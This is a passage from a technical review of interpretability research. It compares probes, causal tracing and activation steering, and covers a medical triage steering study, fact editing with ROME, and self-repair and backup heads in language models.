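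Multiple choice may be adequate for comparing ways of building a vector. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), the mean difference did best on most datasets, both in multiple choice and in written replies rated by GPT-4. But a good method can still produce a vector that fails for a particular behavior, and the predictors of steerability don't rule this out. Braun and, separately, Bhattarai and Alhanai tested these predictors only against multiple-choice scores, so a high signal-to-noise ratio for refusal might predict a large change in the letter the model picks even if the model refuses just as often as before.

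## Medical triage and stored facts: when a readable concept is a poor place to edit

Researchers often train probes to choose where to edit a model, but a layer where a probe reads a concept accurately can be a poor place to change it. Basu and colleagues found this in medical triage. Their probe could tell dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but their edits corrected at most about a quarter of the model's mistakes.

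### The cases and the probe

A physician wrote half of the 400 cases. The other half were real, anonymized messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged every case and agreed that 144 contained a hazard. Not all of the hazards were emergencies. They included severe allergic reactions and suicide risk, but also skipped prescriptions and privacy problems.

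Each model had to say whether a message contained a hazard and what to do about it. Software counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45 percent) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases. Steerling-8B, the concept bottleneck model, detected 51 hazards (35 percent) and raised 78 false alarms.

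Basu and colleagues trained a probe at each of Qwen's 28 layers to separate hazards from benign cases. The best probe, at layer 23, had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The 98.2 percent AUROC and the 45.1 percent detection rate measure different things, although the paper describes the difference between them as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. An AUROC measures only how well the cases are ranked, whereas a detection rate also depends on a cutoff. Suppose a model gives every hazard a 40 percent chance of being dangerous and every benign case a 10 percent chance. Its AUROC is 1, but if it recommends care only above 50 percent, it detects no hazards. Accuracy gives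 a fairer comparison and still shows a large gap. The probe classified 96 percent of the cases correctly, while Qwen's replies were right on 70 percent.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) show in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* how much the cutoff can matter. They revisited a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48 percent of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10 percent of the other cases. They asked several models, including GPT-5-mini, which the service reportedly used, to estimate the probability that each patient needed emergency care. These estimates had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99.

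If missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a model should refer a patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + r), which is 1 in 11 when r is 10. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50 percent, without adding unnecessary referrals. Stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, caught 94 to 100 percent of emergencies without that instruction and raised false alarms on 12 to 28 percent of the other cases.

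Some of Qwen's misses may therefore come from a high cutoff that an instruction could lower. But the cutoff did not fully explain ChatGPT Health's misses, and some of the weaker models in the study hardly responded to the instructions when they ran without step-by-step reasoning.

### What each edit fixed and broke

Basu and colleagues tried four methods on the missed hazards. For each one, they counted the misses it fixed and the correct detections it broke.

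In Steerling, they overwrote 20 named concepts for each case, choosing those whose levels differed most between detected and missed hazards. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 and fixed 20 hazard-related features at their average level on detected hazards, or at twice that level. The other two methods both added a steering vector of length one that pointed from missed toward detected hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

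| Edit | Misses fixed | Detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Steerling, physician-written cases** | | |
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high natural level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| **Qwen, all cases** | | |
| Autoencoder features, either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
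| Layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The concept edits on Steerling mostly seem to have changed its replies at random. Before any edit, the model detected 47 of the 132 physician-written hazards, or 36 percent. If an edit only made the model write a new reply, with the same 36 percent chance of containing one of the listed phrases, it would fix about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. Editing random concepts produced results close to these, and editing hazard concepts did not do significantly better than editing random ones.

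Steerling was also a poor model to correct. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the benign cases, so its replies barely distinguished the two. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, notes that Steerling is a base model, meaning its makers had not trained it to follow instructions such as a triage prompt.

The edited concepts were also about equally active on detected and missed hazards, averaging 0.053 and 0.051. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the maker's description of the model, it also has about 100,000 concepts that it learned on its own and a residual that holds whatever remains. Any of these could let information bypass the edited concepts. In the maker's test, adding concepts changed what the model wrote about, raising a concept score from 0.015 to 0.783. But it is easier to make a model write about a topic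 such as tenants' rights than to make it judge correctly whether a patient is in danger.

The layer 23 vector worked best at strength 10, where it raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. The net gain was 0 at strength 1, 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10, the highest strength tested, so a stronger edit might have done better. But Basu and colleagues built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it might do worse on new messages. The counts also leave out the benign cases, so they would not show any added false alarms.

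### Why a random control matters

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotional content. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that research on neural networks produces similar false findings. Probes can recover information from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and sparse autoencoders find meaningful-looking features in them. Even some causal methods can produce explanations of random networks. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on something known to lack the mechanism being studied, such as a copy of the network with random weights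 or the same data with shuffled labels.

In the triage study, the random concepts served this purpose. Editing hazard concepts corrected 20 percent of Steerling's misses, and without the random concepts for comparison, a reader might have concluded that the method worked but needed a gentler setting. The evidence for the Qwen vector is weaker. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, the random direction lost 6 detections overall while the vector gained 10, which suggests that the vector's direction mattered. But a single random direction can't show how much such results vary. *Dead Salmons* points out that with B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 draws are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible.

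Even after correction for the number of tests, 3,695 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features were significantly associated with hazards, yet fixing the top 20 changed no replies.

This autoencoder was a poor example of the method. No ready-made one existed for Qwen 2.5 7B, so Basu and colleagues trained their own on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 test cases. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, far too many for a sparse autoencoder, so fixing 20 of them may have changed very little.

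Even so, a result of exactly zero is odd. The autoencoder edit passed the activations at layer 14 through the decoder and changed no detections, while adding a random direction of length one at layer 23 changed 14. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the edit, but a software error that kept the edit from reaching the model would give the same result. Measuring how much the edit changed the output probabilities would help distinguish these explanations.

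### What the probe and the scoring may have missed

The probe's high score may overstate how well Qwen represented the hazards to patients. Physicians judged 132 of the 200 invented cases hazardous, but only 12 of the 200 real messages. A classifier that called every invented case a hazard and every real message benign would be right 80 percent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.83, without using any medical information. Invented cases and real messages probably differ in style, and a probe could use that difference to tell them apart.

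The probe's AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, and later layers added less than 0.02. Much of the score may therefore come from the words in the message. Running the probe separately on the invented and the real cases, and on a copy of Qwen with random weights, would show how much.

The scoring had a larger flaw. The prompt presented the patient's message as shared by a care coordinator, so a natural reply was to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The scoring software missed such replies because it searched for a list of phrases such as "call your doctor". With a refined list, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45 to 73 percent. About 40 of its 79 apparent misses were therefore probably scoring errors, which did not require editing the model.

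Basu and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair because they scored edited and unedited runs the same way. But they also used these scores to build the steering vector. If many of the responses scored as missing a hazard actually gave good advice in the third person, the vector may partly encode the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider", and some of the 19 corrections may have changed only the wording.

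The study is good evidence that these edits did not reliably correct these two small models, but much weaker evidence for the paper's broader suggestion that such failures may be fundamental to steering.

### Reading a concept and using it

If the probe does read hazards, its accuracy may help explain why strengthening the concept would do little. Its AUROC is 0.982 over all 144 hazards. Even if every hazard Qwen detected outranked every benign case, the hazards Qwen missed would have to outrank benign cases about 97 percent of the time to produce that figure. The emergency readout would then already be high on the messages Qwen got wrong, so raising it further could not be expected to help much, and the fault would lie somewhere between the concept and the advice.

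*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares the triage result with a similar finding by Roy and colleagues, in which directions from probes detected signs of hallucination but failed to correct it.

Even when a model uses a concept, the best direction for reading it may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises with both the urgency and the length of a message, and the second rises only with its length. The best probe for urgency subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the effect of length, so its direction is (1, −1). But if emergency and routine messages are equally long on average, their average activations differ only in the first number, so the difference between the averages points along (1, 0).

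Suppose later layers read urgency from the first number. Adding a vector of length one along (1, 0) raises that number by 1. Adding a vector of the same length along the probe's direction raises it by only 0.71 and also lowers the second number by 0.71, which makes the message look shorter.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

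w<sub>λ</sub> ∝ (Σ + λI)<sup>−1</sup>Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how the activations vary among examples of the same kind, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels this variation, as the probe did in the example, while a very large λ gives the plain difference between the averages. They compared the directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

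In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain difference had 0.60 to 0.89. But for truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the plain difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, though a direction between them usually did better than either. Basu and colleagues avoided this particular problem because they steered with a difference between averages, not with the probe's weights.

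Sadeghi and Becker also found that steering mainly changed answers that models were unsure of. They steered models toward "I don't know" on factual questions. When the models had given a wrong answer that they rarely repeated in five more tries, steering increased how often they declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points. When they had repeated the wrong answer at least four times, the increase was only 2 to 5 percentage points. The triage vector may likewise have corrected only the misses that the model was already close to getting right.

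A concept that is hard to edit can still be useful to read. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that flags messages for a person to check, so the model would not need to act on what the probe detects.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Probes show where information is readable, but not where the model uses it. Causal tracing is meant to address this by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact.

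Tracing takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally. In their example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one token and a few neighboring layers, and see how far the probability recovers.

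The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(p<sub>restored</sub> − p<sub>noisy</sub>) / (p<sub>normal</sub> − p<sub>noisy</sub>)

If restoring the activations around layer 6 raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 50 percent. This would suggest that those activations carry much of the information about where the Space Needle is.

Earlier researchers had used such results, averaged over many facts, to choose layers for ROME, a method that changes a fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer. A ROME edit is permanent, unlike most edits discussed so far. It trains the model to give a false answer to a prompt, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. The measure of success is the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

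Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already got right. They then edited each fact at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better at layers where that fact's tracing effect is large. The test is like comparing effects across trials, except that each data point is one fact at one layer.

| What predicts the success of an edit | Share of variance explained |
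|---|---|
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| The choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, tracing added almost nothing to predictions of how easily a fact could be changed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME's high success rate may partly explain this. Its average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

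The tracing results contributed most when they made the edit resemble the tracing experiment, by adding the same noise to the subject and training the model to give the true answer anyway. Even then, editing the same early or middle layer for every fact worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing where a fact passes through the model during a run is a different problem from finding where to edit it. An edit only has to put a new answer where later layers will pick it up, and many layers may allow this even if the fact is not normally stored there. They tested only short English prompts and two older models, so the results might differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

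### When almost any location works

The same issue arises with steering. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied attention heads, the units within an attention block that each move information between tokens. They used probes to choose the 16 of 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model that best separated true from false answers. Adding simple steering vectors at these heads made the model more truthful, while adding them at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This seems to be strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

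They then replaced the simple vectors with trained edits, each optimized to make true answers more likely while changing only the selected heads. Editing random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as editing all the heads. Of 24 random heads, five worked that well when each was edited on its own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

The random heads could affect truthfulness, and had looked useless only because the simple edits were poor. A successful edit at one location is therefore weak evidence that the concept is there, unless similar effort at other locations fails.

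### Heads chosen by their effect on the reply

*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, February 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its method is meant to steer whole replies, for example to make a model answer in verse. No single word marks a reply as verse, so the method uses the probability of the entire text.

They start with two prompts that differ only in one instruction, "Respond in prose" or "Respond in verse", and record the model's reply to each. They then run the prose prompt again but replace one head's output, z, with its value from the verse run. The head's score is

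log P(verse reply | prose prompt, z replaced) − log P(prose reply | prose prompt, z replaced)

A high score means the replacement makes the verse reply more likely relative to the prose reply. They average the scores over 50 pairs of prompts and steer the highest-scoring heads. A version that needs less compute estimates the scores from gradients.

They tested this on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with roughly 11 to 14 billion parameters, using three steering methods. For each, they tried 12 shares of heads and 10 strengths. A reply counted as a success only if another language model gave it top marks for the concept, fluency and relevance. The table shows the average success rate over all these settings.

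| How they chose the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Replacing a head's output | 0.40 |
| The gradient estimate | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting a head's output to zero | 0.26 |

Choosing heads by their effect on the reply was better than choosing them with probes, but not always. With one steering method, probes did much better at getting Qwen to write verse, scoring 0.45 against 0.20. The averages also include settings that steered half or all of the heads, where the choice matters less or not at all, so they probably understate the advantage when only a few heads are steered.

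The last row shows that a causal test isn't enough by itself. Setting a head's output to zero tests whether the model needs that head to prefer one reply over the other, but not whether changing the head's output can produce the other reply. Editing heads chosen this way steered the model no better than editing random ones.

### Why the two findings differ

Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly helped them choose where to edit, while Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that a causal test did help, though the experiments differ in several ways.

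| | Editing facts | Steering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Desired output | A new, false answer | A reply the model already gives to another prompt |
| Test of location | Restores the true answer after noise | Moves the model toward the desired reply |
| Edit | Rewrites weights, optimized for each fact | Usually adds or inserts an average activation |
| Success without a good choice of location | Above 96% at most layers | 27% with random heads |

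One important difference is how closely the test resembles the edit. Replacing a head's output with its value from the verse run is almost a small version of steering toward verse, whereas restoring a true fact in a noisy prompt is very different from training the model to give a false one.

The strength of the editing method also matters. ROME optimizes each edit and can succeed almost anywhere, so the choice of layer matters little as long as it isn't the last. Adding an average difference lacks this flexibility, so the choice of location matters more. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found the same pattern. At least one version of their method beat the probes or the random choice in 94 percent of comparisons when the edit was an average difference, but in 44 percent when the edit was trained, which fits what Wang and Veitch found.

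For simple edits, steering every head at low strength often worked about as well as steering a selected few, although it sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant. Steering the smallest sets of selected heads tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while steering all the heads at low strength caused very little loss.

A researcher could run a similar test on the triage model with two nearly identical messages, one whose hazard Qwen detects and one whose hazard it misses. She would copy one head's output at a time from the first run into the second and measure whether urgent advice became more likely. This would select heads by their effect on the advice, whereas Basu and colleagues chose layers by how well a readout separated the cases. She would still have to try the resulting edit on new messages, including benign ones.

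## Models that restore their output after an edit

Setting heads' outputs to zero to decide which ones to steer worked no better than picking heads at random, possibly because later parts of the network can change their own output and restore much of the answer when a head's contribution is removed. An experimenter then sees little change, even though the model was using what the edit removed. A language model can also recover more slowly, by writing several sentences affected by the edit and then starting its answer again.

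### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts the next name after prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary". The right name's output score was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3 percent of the time.

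Wang and colleagues studied how a model completes a sentence with the name that hasn't been repeated, and traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and three heads late in the network copy the remaining name to the output. Two more heads lower the score of the name they read. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

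They ablated the three copying heads at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removed the information about who should get the drink, but the margin fell by only 5 percent. Eight other heads, which they called backup heads, now supplied much of the answer. Four of these had already behaved much like the copying heads, but the rest were more varied, and one had mainly copied the wrong name. The opposing heads also became weaker, and one began to raise the margin.

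In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with different sentences and set the three heads to zero. The margin fell 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The edit itself causes much of this bypass, whereas the side channels in the bird classifiers carry information whether or not anyone corrects a concept.

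### How an effect of 3 can look like an effect of 1

The direct effect of an edit to a component is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value. The total effect also includes the responses of all the later components. Suppose the margin for "Mary" has these sources:

| Source | Before the edit | After ablating the copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | 3.0 | 0 |
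| Backup heads | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Opposing heads | −1.0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Margin | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The ablation removes a direct contribution of 3, but the margin falls by only 1 because the backup heads add 1 and the opposing heads stop subtracting 1. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair as the change in the output score minus the change in the ablated component's direct contribution, which here is −1 − (−3) = 2.

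Removing the copying heads reduces the margin by a quarter (their total effect), even though they contribute three quarters of it in the unedited model (their direct effect). Someone who wants to change the model's behavior needs the total effect, but it would mislead someone trying to explain how the model normally finds the answer.

A total effect of zero is even harder to interpret. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an output y = x + f, where x is the component to be ablated and f is a later component that responds to it. If f is always −x, then y is zero with or without the ablation, and x never influences the output. If f is normally zero but supplies the missing value when x is ablated, then y also stays the same, even though x normally supplies all of it. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by measuring f before the edit.

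### How much comes back

McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. In one example, after they ablated layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These compensating changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score, so a direct effect of 3 would produce a total effect of about 0.9.

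Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup parts. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it could still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

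Removing a whole layer is a large edit, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of models while the models read ordinary text. The models compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount of this self-repair varied greatly, even for the same head on different tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. An ablation may therefore have a much weaker or stronger effect on a few test prompts than on others.

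### Proposed causes

Some self-repair requires no backup at all. Before computing the output scores, a model divides the final activations by a number S that is proportional to their length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the activations, so removing it makes them shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda show that, if no later component responds, the right token's score changes by

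(S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct contribution)

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2 percent difference in length offsets more than half of the head's effect. On tokens where a head mattered most, rescaling restored about 30 percent of its direct effect on average in many layers. This figure is rough because individual percentages varied so widely that Rushing and Nanda capped them at 0 and 100.

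The final rescaling multiplies all the scores by essentially the same factor, so it can restore the size of a token's lead but cannot change which token is ahead. If a model always picks the most likely token, this part of self-repair does not change its output.

A second cause is that later neurons were partly canceling the part that was removed. If a head adds 1 point to a score and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this canceling. In one Llama model, the last MLP block has 11,008 neurons, yet the most important one offset at least a tenth of a head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the ten most important on more than 16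 percent of the tokens. Disabling the neurons that restore the output on one prompt would therefore do little to prevent self-repair on the next.

Backup heads need a different explanation. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer reduces the error left by earlier layers. If no head has yet copied the name, the signal that a name is needed is still present, and a later head responds to it. To support this idea, they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the activations that the main copying heads normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names. However, some heads with more basic jobs, such as copying information from the previous token, do not seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda also warn that an ablation can produce activations that no real text would produce, so some apparent repair may be a side effect of the ablation.

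Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any edit. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers add to the activations. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two additions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's addition, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer corrected selectively, almost completely reversing some of the main directions in the previous layer's addition and strengthening others by about half.

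If a steering vector lies along a direction that the next layer reverses, a probe at the edited layer will detect the full edit, but a probe one layer later may detect almost nothing. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering often needs large strengths, since the reversal began to weaken once they had more than doubled a layer's addition. They did not test this by steering a model. The pattern also cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because GPT-2 was one of the two model families that did not show it.

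### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

The usual way to find important components is to ablate them one at a time, but this can miss a backup completely. Let q be 1 when the main heads are working and 0 when they are not, and let b be the same for a backup. Suppose the output is

q + (1 − q)b

While the main heads are intact (q = 1), the output is 1 regardless of the backup's value b, so ablating the backup has no effect, just like ablating an irrelevant head. Once the main heads are removed, q = 0 and the output equals b, so it depends entirely on the backup.

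Gong and colleagues' method, from July 2026, uses this difference. It has four steps:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output scores change.
2. Ablate the main heads together and take the result as a new baseline.
3. Ablate each candidate again, this time with the main heads already missing.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

The method gives more weight to score changes for likely tokens than for unlikely ones. It needs no labels for the right answer, but a researcher must already know which heads are the main ones.

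On GPT-2 small, the method ranked 141 heads, including the eight known backups, with an AUROC of 0.941. It placed four of the backups in its top eight, where a random ranking would place fewer than one on average. The best standard method that examines only the intact model had an AUROC of 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the main heads, without subtracting the effects measured before the removal, gave 0.758. Removing other sets of three heads instead, with similar damage to the model, gave about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the edit disturbs the model.

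The researchers then checked whether the top eight heads restored the answer. They removed the main heads while holding these eight at their values from an unedited run, so the eight could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90 points. Holding eight random heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.27 points on average, though the amount varied a lot.

A simpler method finds nearly the same heads without ablating anything. It ranks heads by how closely their activity follows that of the main heads, and its AUROC was 0.93. Gong and colleagues argue that their method better identifies the backups' role. They removed the main heads along with each method's top eight heads, then measured how far the margin was from the one left after removing the known backups. The average difference was 0.99 points for their method, 1.79 for the simpler one and 1.24 for random heads, so the advantage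 of their method is modest.

The evidence from other cases is weaker. The method's scores agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it chose accounted for more of the models' behavior than random heads did, but they accounted for more than the next most active heads of the same kind, a stronger comparison, in only five.

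### Restarting in the middle of a reply

All of this compensation happens while the model computes a single token. A model that writes a long reply can also compensate in later tokens, because it takes its earlier words as input. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this by steering five models toward irrelevant topics while the models answered 38 practical questions, such as how to organize a closet.

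They chose autoencoder features unrelated to each question and added one feature's direction at every token of the reply. For each feature, they set the strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. Another language model scored the replies and counted a new attempt only when the steered model openly started again, for example by writing "wait, that's not right".

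In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a reasonable explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, perhaps because the steering was still on.

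Steered models rarely restarted an answer and improved it. Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 replies, and the new attempt was better in about half of these, or 3.8 percent of all replies. The rate was below 1 percent in the four smaller models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 replies. Steering the large model with directions taken from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate, 3.6 percent, so the recoveries do not depend on autoencoder features.

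These figures leave out cases where a model drifts back to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure these recoveries with a broader scoring prompt, but replies that scored at least 8 out of 10 with it averaged only 3.3 when a human scored them, so they did not use it. The smaller models may therefore recover more often than these figures show. The difference between the large and smaller models may also not be due to size, because the only large model in the study was also trained differently.

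Instructing the large model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 percent and its rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

### Detecting the error and staying on topic

A model could restart because something inside it detects the steering, or because the text so far doesn't answer the question. To distinguish between these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies written under steering. They gave these to Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its own reply and let it continue without steering.

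| Condition | Replies with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening supplied, no steering | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Steered throughout | 2–3% | About 50% |

Off-topic text alone triggered restarts, so the restarts are not evidence that the model monitors its own activations. The success rates also suggest steering makes corrections worse. The difference in restart rates is less certain because the researchers needed long off-topic openings. This requirement excluded questions where the steered model had corrected itself early, which lowered the steered model's restart rate from 7.4 percent.

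After a restart, the steering vector keeps pushing every new token toward the wrong topic, yet some replies stay mostly on the question. One explanation is that each sentence about the question makes the next more likely to be about it too. A second experiment tested this on 447 recoveries. For each, the researchers produced an on-topic opening without steering, the same length as the text that had followed the original restart, and let the steered model continue from it. They then scored only the continuation for relevance.

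| Text scored | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Steered reply with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening raised the score by about 22 points, while the text after a natural restart scored about 46 points above the baseline. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the sustained recovery. The rest might come from the specific words of the correction, which could help more than a general on-topic passage, or from an internal process that counteracts the steering.

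The unexplained half may be smaller than it looks. The researchers define a recovery as a restart that improved the answer. If all 447 cases met that definition, the replies in the last row were selected because they went well, while the continuations in the row above were not. Similarly, comparing responders with non-responders would have made the heart drugs look better than they were. The supplied openings may also have answered much of the question already, leaving less relevant material for the continuation to add. Continuing each failed restart as well as each successful one would give a fairer estimate.

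The researchers also looked for internal features that contribute to restarts. They paired the model's normal answers with the right questions and with the wrong ones, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. They then set these features to zero while steering.

| Edit in addition to steering | Replies with a restart | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.8% |
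| The 26 features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The first attempts were about equally bad in all three conditions, so the edit did not reduce restarts by improving the original answers. With thousands of replies in each row, the reduction is unlikely to be chance, and the comparison with random features shows that it was not a general effect of removing active features. On 20 new questions, successful recoveries fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, but with fewer than 250 replies per condition, that is a difference of about three replies.

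This is reasonable evidence that the features contribute to restarts, but not that they form an error detector. About half of them were no more active when the answer didn't fit the question, and removing only those that were more active when it did fit also reduced recoveries on the new questions. Three quarters of the restarts remained after the ablation. Other features may have caused these all along, or may have compensated for the ablated ones, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

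Steering meant to make a model safer could meet the same resistance. A model steered to urge immediate care might tell the woman with the numb arm to call an ambulance, then retract the advice two sentences later. McKenzie and colleagues raise this general concern but tested only steering toward irrelevant topics. A researcher can check for such reversals by scoring the whole reply, not just its opening.

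### Does having several routes to an answer limit all edits?

Philosophers call a function multiply realizable if different physical arrangements can carry it out. Name copying in GPT-2 small is an example, because different sets of attention heads can do it. If most of a model's abilities are like this, editing one component may never reliably change behavior as intended, and it may make little sense to ask which component is responsible for a behavior.

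Even in this small model, the alternatives are hard to list completely. Wang and colleagues compared the full model with a reduced one that kept only the heads in their explanation, including the eight backups. They searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the two models differently. In the worst case, the two models' margins differed by 3.09 points, almost as much as the full model's normal margin. The full model must therefore have had ways of doing the task, or of interfering with it, that the explanation left out.

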